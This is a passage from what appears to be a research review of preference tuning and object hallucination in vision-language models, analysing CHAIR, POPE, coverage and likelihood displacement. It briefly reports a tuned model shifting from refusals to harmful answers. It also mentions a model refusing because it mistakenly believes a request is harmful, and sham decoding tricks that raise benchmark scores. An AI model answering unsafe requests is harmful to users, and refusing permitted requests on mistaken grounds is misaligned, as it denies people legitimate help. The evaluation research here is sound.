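The training adjusted only a short learned prefix placed before the instruction and left the vision-language model unchanged, so the model must already have had the information it needed to avoid most of the false objects. By comparison, written instructions to avoid hallucination lowered CHAIRi only to 20.9 percent and reduced coverage by 8.2 points.

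The result comes from a single training run, and the reward used the same kind of COCO object labels as the test, so part of the improvement may be a preference for objects that the test can recognise. Still, it suggests that the training reward contributed substantially to the loss of coverage in models like CHAIR-DPO.

### How far the result extends

Lee studied one model from 2023 with one prompt and greedy decoding, and measured only objects. Errors in colour, number or position might follow a different pattern.

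The choice of tuned models also favours the finding. Lee tested a fifth model, POVID, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on answers with inserted errors, but left it out of the main analysis because it had not lost coverage. POVID's coverage on COCO rose from 80.5 to 81.4 percent, but its tuning did not clearly reduce hallucination. Its CHAIRi fell by only 0.72 points, which could be chance, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 47.2 to 58.0 percent and its AMBER CHAIR score rose from 7.50 to 9.80. Lee excluded two further models because the test code could not reproduce them reliably. All four remaining models lost coverage, but because of these exclusions, that result does not show how common such losses are.

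Early stopping is also only one way to make the base model more cautious. When Lee asked it for a brief description, it reproduced 27 percent of RLAIF-V's gain on COCO, 28 percent of CHAIR-DPO's and 33 percent of CSR's. These shares are far smaller than with early stopping, mainly because the brief descriptions still covered 79.0 percent of the objects, more than any of the four tuned models did. With that small loss of coverage, CHAIRi fell from 14.39 to 11.46. Early stopping at the same coverage gives 13.15, although the difference could be chance. On AMBER, the brief request was better than early stopping by 0.83 points, and the interval excludes zero. The base model can therefore trade coverage for accuracy more efficiently than it does with early stopping, and a better control might reduce the tuned models' remaining gain.

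*Beyond Seeing* (2026) reports that preference tuning lowered AMBER CHAIR from 7.7 percent to 5.2–5.6 percent, and coverage from 51.7 percent to 49.6–50.4 percent. The scores before tuning are close to those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee's early stopping lowers that model's CHAIR by roughly one point when it brings coverage to about 50 percent. If the same holds here, early stopping would account for less than half of the drop in CHAIR.

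Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, tuned three models on 8,000 preference pairs, with ordinary DPO and with methods that also compare images, including their own, called OPPO. These are their AMBER results:

| Model | CHAIR: base → DPO → OPPO | Coverage: base → DPO → OPPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.8 → 6.5 → 2.3 | 50.1 → 55.5 → 59.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 8.7 → 6.2 → 3.9 | 61.1 → 61.2 → 58.0 |
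| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 → 4.4 → 4.0 | 54.6 → 54.9 → 55.8 |

With DPO, LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at the same coverage, which early stopping cannot achieve. The methods that reduced its hallucination rate further also lowered coverage by about three points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models, DPO raised coverage slightly but reduced the already low hallucination rate by only 0.2 points.

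The LLaVA-1.5 results contradict Lee's. Coverage rose by 5 to 9 points on the same base model, with training data drawn partly from RLAIF-V. Different training recipes could explain this, but one of the DPO results makes the comparison harder to trust. On Object HalBench, the share of false mentions fell from 26.5 to 7.2 percent, while the share of descriptions with an error rose from 54.7 to 58.1 percent. Both can be true only if the tuned model mentions far more objects than before or makes far fewer errors in each description that has any. An equal-coverage comparison on Qwen2.5-VL or a later model would better test whether Lee's finding extends beyond LLaVA-1.5.

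## On yes/no questions, do tuned models see better or say no more often?

POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the image, so a model cannot improve its score by choosing what to mention. But a lower share of false yes answers after tuning may mean that the model distinguishes present from absent objects better, or only that it needs more evidence to answer yes.

### Sensitivity and criterion

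Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for the object, and that the model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Over many questions the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for images that contain the object and one for images that do not. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread. The criterion, $k$ below, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

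$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects to which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects to which it says yes. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. A positive $k$ means the model leans towards answering no.

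Suppose we ask three models about forks, using 100 photographs that contain one and 100 that do not:

| Model | Yes with a fork | Yes without a fork | Accuracy | Share of yes answers that are wrong | F1 | $d'$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90 | 50 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Stricter criterion | 67 | 20 | 73.5% | 23% | 72% | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Better seeing | 90 | 20 | 85% | 18% | 86% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

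The stricter model is more accurate than the base model and fewer of its yes answers are wrong, but it is no better at telling whether there is a fork. Saying yes less often avoids 30 false yes answers but also makes it miss 23 real forks. F1 has the opposite weakness because it ignores correct no answers. Here, a model could raise its F1 from 72 to 75 percent just by saying yes more often. The distortion can be worse on unbalanced tests. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which covers damaged buildings, notes that when most cases are positive, a looser criterion can raise recall, accuracy and F1 without making the model better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

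In the formula for the three explanations, a change in $a$, the general readiness to commit, shifts the criterion but doesn't change $d'$. A greater weight on visual evidence raises $d'$. Prior suppression can also raise $d'$ on POPE's adversarial set, where the absent objects are likely given the scene, because a weaker prior then reduces false alarms more than it reduces hits. A higher $d'$ on that set alone is therefore not proof of better grounding.

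### The base model with a shifted threshold

Because POPE's questions are balanced, accuracy $A$ and the yes ratio $Y$ determine both rates:

$$H = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad F = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On the random set, Lee measured an accuracy of 88.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82.8 percent for RLAIF-V, the tuned version with the best captions at equal coverage. The yes ratio fell from 40.6 to 33.5 percent. Applying the formulas to these figures shows that the hit rate fell from 79.0 to 66.3 percent and the false-alarm rate from 2.2 to 0.7 percent. With 1,500 questions whose correct answer is yes and 1,500 whose correct answer is no, tuning prevented about 22 false yes answers and lost about 190 correct ones.

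To test whether tuning had changed anything besides the threshold, Lee added a constant to the base model's log-odds of yes against no, chosen so that the base model's yes ratio matched the tuned model's. This is the yes/no counterpart of ending captions early, and Lee again set the constant on one set of images and tested it on another.

| Model | Accuracy, random set | Yes ratio | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy minus matched base model, all three sets | Same answer as matched base model |
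|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 2.2 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 82.8 | 33.5 | 66.3 | 0.7 | −0.20 to −0.12 | 96.5–96.9% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 87.7 | 39.4 | 77.1 | 1.7 | 0.08 to 0.34 | 98.2–98.8% |
| CSR | 88.4 | 40.4 | 78.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 to 0.26 | 99.2–99.4% |
| HA-DPO | 86.6 | 38.2 | 74.8 | 1.6 | −0.79 to −0.04 | 94.1–95.3% |

After matching, every tuned model's accuracy is within 0.8 points of the base model's. Three of the twelve 95 percent intervals exclude zero, two slightly in the tuned model's favour and one slightly against it. Lee did not correct for multiple comparisons.

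RLAIF-V is the most informative test because its yes ratio changed most. Its intervals rule out an accuracy gain of more than 0.42 points over the shifted base model on any of the three sets. The two models also lost largely the same yes answers. On the random set, each has a yes ratio about 7 percentage points below the unshifted model's. If both only switched answers from yes to no, their 96.9 percent agreement means that they share nearly four fifths of the switches. The shifted base model loses its least confident yes answers, so RLAIF-V's losses look more like a general shift toward no than a shift on particular objects.

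The near-perfect agreement of CHAIR-DPO and CSR is less impressive, since neither model's answers had changed much. Still, tuning cut CHAIR-DPO's share of false object mentions in captions by almost three quarters while lowering its hit rate on POPE by only two points. Whatever made it omit objects from captions hardly affected its answers to direct questions about them.

POVID, the tuned model that had not lost coverage in its captions, shows that preference tuning does not always make a model say no more often. Its yes ratio rose from 40.6 to 43.2 percent on the random set and from 43.9 to 48.3 percent on the adversarial set. At matched yes ratios, its accuracy was about the same as the base model's on those two sets and 0.85 points lower on the popular set (interval 0.45 to 1.31).

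Shifting the threshold also avoids the assumption in $d'$ that the two bell curves have the same spread. On the adversarial set, $d'$ is 2.16 for the base model and 2.32 for RLAIF-V. Shifting only the base model's threshold to match RLAIF-V's yes ratio gives an accuracy that implies a $d'$ of about 2.35. The spreads evidently differ, so $d'$ rises as this model becomes stricter. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between models with different yes ratios is therefore weak evidence that one of them sees better.

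### Contrastive decoding and the opposite shift

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, made a related argument about contrastive decoding, the family of text-generation methods that includes VCD. These methods run the model twice, once normally and once with an input meant to provoke hallucination, such as a noisy image, and then push the answer away from the second result. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered no when given a noisy image, so pushing away from those answers made it say yes more often.

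VCD's extra yes answers improved accuracy when the model leaned toward no and reduced it when the model leaned toward yes. On POPE's random set, the unmodified model answered yes to 39.2 percent of the questions. VCD raised that to 46.4 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On an adversarial set built from a different image collection, GQA, the unmodified model answered yes to 54.0 percent of the questions. VCD raised that to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

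Yin and colleagues then built sham methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. Another changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. This second method scored 89.6 percent on POPE's random set, a point above VCD.

A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), reduced the sham to a single constant added to the log-odds of yes for all 9,000 POPE questions. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 percent, while the best of three contrastive methods reached 85.9. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, which favours it slightly. In a second comparison without this problem, they replaced VCD's adjustment for each question with its average over all questions.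 Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.5 percent, so the part of the adjustment that depended on the question was lowering accuracy.

These experiments did not involve preference tuning, and contrastive decoding mostly adds yes answers, while most of Lee's tuned models gave fewer of them. The same control is still useful for preference tuning. A rise of about a point in this model's POPE accuracy is not evidence of better vision unless it beats the constant used as a control.

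### When saying no raises accuracy

Whether HA-DPO appears to help depends on how often the base model says yes before tuning. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the method, report that on the adversarial set it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes ratio from 60.9 to 56.2 percent and raised accuracy from 79.8 to 81.5 percent. Lee tested the released model and found that the yes ratio fell from 43.9 to 41.2 percent and accuracy from 85.1 to 83.7 percent. In both studies, tuning made the model say yes less often, which looks like progress if the base model says yes too often but like damage if it already says no too often.

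Differences in prompt wording and in how researchers read off the answer could explain why one base model had yes ratios of 61 and 44 percent on the same test. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B once and scored its answers in two ways. The first compared the model's scores for the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no", which it never writes in this position. The second also included the capitalised forms, which it does write. On the adversarial set, the first method gave a yes ratio of 76.0 percent and an F1 of 76.1 percent, while the second gave 45.2 and 82.2 percent. None of the six papers they surveyed stated which method it had used, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for judging what tuning did.

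Newer models can lean even further towards no. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.5 percent on the popular set, below LLaVA-1.5-7B's 85.6, although 98 percent of its yes answers were right. It missed nearly a third of the objects that were there. The correct answer was yes for half the questions, but the model said yes to only 35 percent, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 85 percent even if every yes had been right. Training it to say yes more often could raise its score without improving its use of the image, while training that made it say no even more often would probably lower the score.

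### Tuned models whose sensitivity may have risen

Post-training can change the sensitivity ($d'$) of a model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six text-only models before and after post-training. When the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, $d'$ fell by 0.34 on average, even though simple classifiers could still separate the texts using the models' internal states. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. A low $d'$ therefore may not mean the model lacks the information, and tuning could in principle improve POPE answers by making better use of what the image encoder already supplies.

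In Zhao and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP-13B, most of the accuracy gain on the adversarial set appears to come from saying no more often. Accuracy rose from 74.5 to 80.7 percent while the yes ratio fell from 69.4 to 55.4 percent, and the derived $d'$ rose only from 1.68 to 1.77. If the bell-curve model is roughly right, moving the base model's threshold to match the new yes ratio would have raised accuracy to about 79.5 percent, accounting for about five of the six points gained.

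Their largest gain was for MiniGPT-4, which rose from 51.3 to 75.7 percent on the same set. Its derived $d'$ rose from about 0.8 to 1.4, more than a change of threshold would normally produce. But the base model said yes to 98.4 percent of the questions, so the estimate of its sensitivity depends on about 48 no answers out of 3,000 and on the far tails of the bell curves, where the assumption of equal spread matters most. MiniGPT-4 was also the only one of their three models that received ordinary supervised training alongside the preference pairs. It may have learned to see better, or just to answer yes/no questions, and either change may have come from the supervised training rather than preference tuning.

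A more recent candidate is AVES-DPO, a method from *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) that trains a model on corrected versions of its own answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised adversarial accuracy from 82.9 to 83.7 percent and left F1 unchanged at 82.2. These figures correspond to a drop in the hit rate from about 79 to 75 percent and in the false-alarm rate from about 13 to 8 percent, so $d'$ rose from 1.9 to 2.1. The gain is about as large as RLAIF-V's, which disappeared when Lee shifted the base model's threshold, though AVES-DPO changed the yes ratio by only half as much. On the 13-billion-parameter version, AVES-DPO lowered accuracy from 84.4 to 84.0 percent and left $d'$ at about 2.0.

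*P²-DPO* (2026) reports higher F1 on POPE for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL models. Qwen2.5-VL tends to answer no, so its higher F1 could come entirely from answering yes more often. To tell whether its grounding improved, we need the yes ratio or, better, a comparison with the base model after shifting its yes/no threshold.

By contrast, ordinary DPO in *Beyond Seeing* barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on the adversarial set. The tuned model gave about 12 fewer false yes answers on the 1,500 questions whose correct answer was no, and about 16 fewer correct yes answers on the 1,500 whose correct answer was yes. Its $d'$ stayed at about 2.2. Yet the same training cut the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a false object from 53.0 to 37.7 percent. None of these studies compared its tuned model with a base model at the same yes ratio, so Lee's analysis, which found no clear gain in sensitivity,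 remains the only direct test.

### What POPE cannot measure

POPE's questions name the object, so they cannot show whether a model would have mentioned it unprompted. CHAIR-DPO's results suggest that the ability to answer such questions and the ability to write accurate captions can change almost independently. A tuned model could therefore write better captions without a measurable change on POPE, and RLAIF-V may well be an example.

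Zhao and colleagues also criticise POPE's narrow scope. Like CHAIR, it covers only the presence of 80 kinds of object. It requires a yes or no answer, so a model can't say that an object is too blurred to identify.

POPE uses unaltered photographs, so it tests for absent objects only in scenes that already lacked them when photographed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) adds counterfactual images and separately reports how often models correctly answer "no" to questions about them. It also reports how far the yes ratio is from 50 percent.

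*To See or To Please* (2026) uses the rise in the yes ratio from POPE's random set to its adversarial set to measure how strongly priors about commonly paired objects lead to false yes answers. In Lee's figures, that rise was 3.3 points for the base model and 1.1 for RLAIF-V. Weaker priors would shrink the rise, but so would a stricter threshold for answering yes, which reduces false yes answers of every kind. Separating the two explanations requires an image-swap test.

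## Have tuned models learned to check the image or to avoid suspect words?

Researchers can test whether tuning changed a model's use of the image by keeping the words fixed and changing the photograph. Lee did this with five tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only RLAIF-V separated real from false objects more strongly with the right photograph than with a wrong one.

### Scoring one caption with two photographs

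Lee took the base model's captions for 500 COCO images, which contain 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of false ones. The tuned models wrote nothing in this test. Each one received the finished caption word by word, and Lee recorded the probability it gave to the first token of every object word. The change caused by tuning is

$$d = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(\text{object word} \mid m, q, \text{caption so far}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{object word} \mid m, q, \text{caption so far})$$

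Lee defines selectivity as $d_g - d_h$, where $d_g$ is the average of $d$ over real objects and $d_h$ is the average over false ones. A positive value means that tuning made false objects less probable relative to real ones.

A model can be selective without using the image, because false objects tend to come late in a caption and some kinds of object are wrong more often than others. Lee therefore repeated the scoring with another photograph from the set. The labels "real" and "false" still refer to the original photograph, so the selectivity that remains comes mostly from the words. Subtracting it from the original selectivity gives the image dependence. All values are in nats.

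| Model | Real objects ($d_g$) | False objects ($d_h$) | Selectivity, right image | Selectivity, wrong image | Image dependence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
| CSR | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |
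| POVID | 0.12 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.62 (−1.13 to −0.14) |

About four fifths of RLAIF-V's selectivity disappears when the model is given the wrong photograph. This is the best evidence so far that preference tuning can make a model's choice of objects depend more on the image.

Tuning also made RLAIF-V much less likely to name objects, including real ones. Log-probability fell by 6.92 nats for false objects, which makes them about 1,000 times less probable, and by 2.70 nats for real objects, which is a factor of about 15. Better use of evidence alone would not lower the probability of real objects. The model does not stop writing sooner, since tuning lowered the log-probability of ending the caption at the end of a sentence by 9.5 nats. This fits RLAIF-V's own captions, which are slightly longer than the base model's but name about a third fewer objects.

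CHAIR-DPO shows the pattern expected from prior suppression. It makes false objects about 42 percent less probable and hardly changes real ones, but it separates the two equally well when given an unrelated photograph. Avoiding words that are often wrong can still improve captions. At equal coverage, CHAIR-DPO hallucinated less than the early-stopped base model on both COCO sets, but the test with unrelated photographs gives no evidence that this advantage came from using the image.

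CSR, HA-DPO and POVID separated real from false objects slightly better with the wrong photograph. Taken at face value, this result means that tuning made their choice of objects depend less on the image, but the way the test measures change could also produce small negative values.

### How caution can look like use of the image

The simple formula for the three explanations adds up effects on log-odds. A general fall in readiness to commit lowers the log-odds equally with either photograph, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Lee's scores are log-probabilities, which the same fall lowers only a little when a word is almost certain and more when it is doubtful, so it does not cancel completely.

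A model can show image dependence even if tuning has only made it more cautious. Suppose that with the right photograph the base model gives a real object a probability of 95 percent and a false one 50 percent, and that with the wrong photograph it gives each 5 percent. Tuning then divides the odds of every object word by 20, whatever the image. With the right photograph, the real object falls to 49 percent, a loss of 0.67 nats, and the false one falls to 4.8 percent, a loss of 2.35 nats, so the selectivity is 1.68 nats. With the wrong photograph, both lose 2.95 nats and the selectivity is zero. The image dependence is the difference between the two selectivities, 1.68 nats.

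The same arithmetic can produce the small negative values. If tuning divides only the false object's odds by 1.8, again regardless of the image, the selectivity is 0.34 with the right photograph and 0.57 with the wrong one. CSR's results look much like this, so they could come from prior suppression alone, without any loss of grounding.

The first example assumes that the base model is more confident about real objects than false ones, and Lee found that it is. Among objects named only in the base model's caption, its confidence ranked a real object above a false one 68 to 69 percent of the time. With a swapped image, the figure fell to 52 to 54 percent, close to chance. The base model was therefore already using the image, and part of RLAIF-V's 3.36 nats may come from applying a stricter threshold to evidence the base model had.

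A stricter threshold for mentioning objects probably does not explain all of RLAIF-V's improvement. Lee tried deleting low-confidence objects from the base model's captions, which is roughly what uniform caution would do. At an intermediate level of coverage, this did worse than ending the captions early, while RLAIF-V did clearly better. Repeating the swap test with log-odds would give a more reliable estimate of how much RLAIF-V's use of the image increased.

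### Words the tuned model would not have written

Scoring fixed text also misses changes in what a tuned model writes before it reaches an object word. CHAIR-DPO lowered the log-probability of false objects by only 0.55 nats on average, yet the share of false objects in its own captions fell from 26.4 to 7.3 percent. Under greedy decoding, a word disappears only when another becomes more probable, and a 0.55-nat drop is enough only when the two were already close.

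Much of CHAIR-DPO's improvement therefore probably happens earlier in the sentence. If the base model wrote "In the background, there is also a", the test gives CHAIR-DPO those words and measures how likely it is to continue with "car". Without them, CHAIR-DPO might have described the dog's fur instead, and the test cannot show whether the image influenced that choice.

POVID has the opposite mismatch. Tuning raised the probability of real objects slightly and lowered the probability of false ones, but it also increased the share of the model's captions that contain a false object.

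More than half of all mentions are repeats, which also affect the averages. Once a caption has mentioned a dog, the text alone makes another mention likely. Scoring only first mentions would focus the test on the words where the image matters most.

### When preferred answers lose probability too

RLAIF-V's lower probability for real objects may partly be a side effect of DPO, which can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls.

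In experiments on text-only models with one prompt and one-word answers, preference training made the preferred answer less likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The change was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

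The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ and compares that vector with its internal state. Training on a one-token pair pushes the state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's, so the score of any token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Suppose the vectors are positions on a line, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Moving from "Never" towards "No" is a step in the positive direction. The step adds each word's position to its score, so "Never" loses 3, "No" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 2. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" has risen much more.

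For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\; \sum_k h^{l}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{w}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the model's internal state just before the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $h^l_k$ is the corresponding state for the rejected answer. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that training can change these states directly. When the score is higher, the two answers are more alike, and the probability of the preferred answer tends to fall more. In the paper's experiments, the score identified the training pairs that contributed most to displacement.

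This matters for hallucination because developers often deliberately make the preferred and rejected descriptions similar, as in RLHF-V and POVID. The similarity removes stylistic clues, but according to this theory it also increases the risk of displacement.

Later work on language models found the same effect more widely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both tend to approach zero. For vision-language models, Wang and colleagues added a term to their loss that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

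Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, tracked displacement while training InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 pairs. They measured each answer's reward, $\beta \log \rho(y)$, which is zero before training. Under DPO, the preferred answers' reward rose at first, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Huang, Zhang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but a reward above zero means the preferred answers were still more probable than before training, so displacement had not occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition.

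Huang and colleagues also argue that the lost probability moves to language priors, so the model abandons visual evidence. As partial support, they report that the POPE score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 after DPO but rose to 89.2 with their own method, which eases the pressure on rejected answers once the gap is wide enough. Without the yes ratio, it is unclear whether DPO weakened the model's use of the image or made it answer "no" more often. They also tracked attention to the image, which is the weight the model gives the image when choosing each word. Under DPO, this weight often declined as the answer grew longer, and with their own method it was on average 4.66 percent higher than under DPO. Because this comparison does not include the untuned model, it does not show that DPO reduced attention to the image.

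Displacement can look like caution when probability moves to a vaguer answer. Suppose a training pair marks "two dogs" as better than "three dogs", and training makes both less likely. If "some dogs" becomes more likely, the model makes fewer counting errors because its answers are vaguer, even though no training pair rewarded vagueness. The model makes a new error if the probability moves to "one dog" instead. Razin and colleagues found an extreme case of displacement when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this.

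None of these experiments establishes that displacement makes tuned models omit objects. Lee's figure of −2.70 nats is for captions written by the base model, not for the preferred answers in RLAIF-V's training data. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring those preferred answers before and after tuning and recording which words gained probability.

### Is the prior gone or only masked?

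A model that no longer writes "fork" after "knife and" may still have an internal prior that favors the word. If tuning has only masked that prior, a different prompt or a little more training could bring the error back.

Research on toxic language gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that tuned models learn to avoid suspect words rather than check the image. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small text-only model, less toxic. The model kept its earlier abilities but bypassed them, and a simple change restored the toxic behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four language models and found that one part of this explanation, that DPO works by dampening a few "toxic neurons", is incomplete. These results are only an analogy for hallucination, because toxicity is a broad style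 of writing, while a language prior is an expectation about particular words.

In vision-language models, the image can still affect the output when the language prior leads the model to name the wrong object. *Revisit What You See* examined 190 points where a model named an object that was not in the image. In 95.8 percent of them, at least one real object was among the 500 most probable tokens (the top 0.33 percent of the vocabulary). Averaged over all caption tokens, real objects scored higher than false ones with the image and lower without it. Tuning could therefore correct some errors by giving more weight to information the model already has.

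In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) edited a prior out of four models' internal states. They showed each model a screenshot, asked where something was, and added a sentence naming an outdated location. The sentence overturned between 4.1 and 33.5 percent of previously correct answers, while irrelevant text overturned at most 3.7 percent. Much of the resulting internal change was similar across examples. In new examples, 32 directions, under 1 percent of the internal state's dimensions, captured 50 to 64 percent of that change.

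Subtracting a quarter of the change along 16 such directions restored the right answer in 60 of 66 failures. The visual information was evidently still available, and the prior had overridden it. However, the edit relied on the model's internal state from a run in which the same example came with irrelevant text and the model answered correctly. An ordinary user would not have that reference. The prior also came from a sentence in the prompt, not from pretraining.

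Gong and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning. Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA before and after DPO, but they tested whether its internal states reflected missing parts of the image. None of these studies tested for the same language prior inside a vision-language model before and after preference tuning, so whether tuning removes such priors or masks them remains open.

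Preference tuning can also change the image encoder if the encoder isn't frozen. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that training an encoder together with a language model through DPO produces more detailed visual representations than ordinary supervised training. This is evidence that preference tuning can improve what a model extracts from an image. Huang and colleagues froze the encoder, so any change in their models came from the language side.

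### Before and after on altered images

Altered photographs test a model's behaviour without access to its internal states. *HII-DPO* masked an object typical of its scene, such as a boat on a waterfront or a train on a railway. It kept about 800 images on which every model tried, including LLaVA-1.5, tended to name the missing object. It then measured how often tuned models said the object was visible and how often they mentioned it in a description.

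| Model | Tuning | Says the missing object is visible | Names it in a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| | HA-DPO | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| | SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% |
| | HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| | Ordinary DPO | 46.2% | 35.0% |
| | SENTINEL | 56.8% | 36.5% |
| | HII-DPO | 43.8% | 17.5% |

SENTINEL trains on preferences between single sentences, and HII-DPO trains on masked photographs from a different collection. Every tuned model in the table made fewer errors, but most still named the missing object in at least a third of their descriptions.

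These rates cannot show why the errors fell, because the object is absent from every test image. A model that says "boat" less often regardless of the image improves as much as one that checks for a boat. Testing the models on the unaltered photographs as well would distinguish the two. The gains are also somewhat exaggerated, because the test uses images on which the untuned models fail, and almost any change to a model will correct some of those failures.

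RLAIF-V is missing from that comparison, and its results elsewhere are mixed. *HII-DPO* also reports results on HallusionBench, which tests for errors caused by visual illusions and by expectations from language. RLAIF-V's accuracy there was 35.4 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for the base model. HA-DPO, POVID and SENTINEL were within a percentage point of the base model.

*VLind-Bench* (2024) provides only weak evidence that RLAIF-V relies less on its language prior than its base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It uses generated pictures, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and a model passes a test only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. RLAIF-V passed 35.7 percent of these tests and LLaVA-1.5-7B passed 0 percent. But RLAIF-V passed only 8.3 percent of the simplest test, which asks whether the statue and an umbrella are in the picture, and guessing would be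 expected to pass 25 percent. The base model passed 0 percent of that test too, the same result a model would get by answering "true" to everything.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* has the missing control, because it asks the same question about surprising and expected images. Prior suppression should raise accuracy on the surprising images and lower it on the expected ones, while better use of the image should raise the first without lowering the second. The benchmark also has a version in which a misleading sentence before the question suggests the expected answer. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

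| Tuning | Surprising images | Expected images | Surprising, with misleading sentence | Expected, with misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 65.7% | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| HA-DPO | 38.5% | 65.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| RLHF-V | 36.3% | 65.3% | 29.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.8% | 65.7% | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| Stopping only | 38.7% | 65.7% | 31.3% | 67.0% |

The last row is Yue and colleagues' method, which teaches a model when to end a description and uses no preference pairs. It should have little effect on one-word answers, so its changes indicate how much scores move for unrelated reasons. On surprising images without the misleading sentence, HA-DPO gained five questions out of 600 and the stopping method gained six. Only HA-DPO's gain of 20 questions with the misleading sentence stands out. HA-DPO's accuracy on expected images also rose, which fits better use of the image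 more closely than suppression of the model's priors.

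## Does preference tuning teach models to decline questions the image cannot answer?

Preference tuning can teach models to decline these questions if the training pairs mark a refusal as the preferred answer. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 88.7 percent of a set of unanswerable questions, up from 34.7 percent. The same method hardly changed InternVL3-8B's refusal rate. Training the models to imitate refusals raised the rate more than DPO did on every model in the study. A model can learn to refuse more often without getting better at noticing what an image lacks, and the tests so far do not rule that out.

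### Refusing, hedging and leaving things out

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, give the example of a picture of three dogs in ornate costumes and a question about which event they are attending. The picture does not settle this. A model that avoids naming an event can respond in several ways:

- It can refuse for lack of evidence and say that the picture does not show which event it is.
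- It can refuse for another reason, such as a mistaken belief that the request is harmful, or give no reason.
- It can hedge, for example by saying that the dogs may be at a costume party.
- It can describe the costumes and silently leave the event out.

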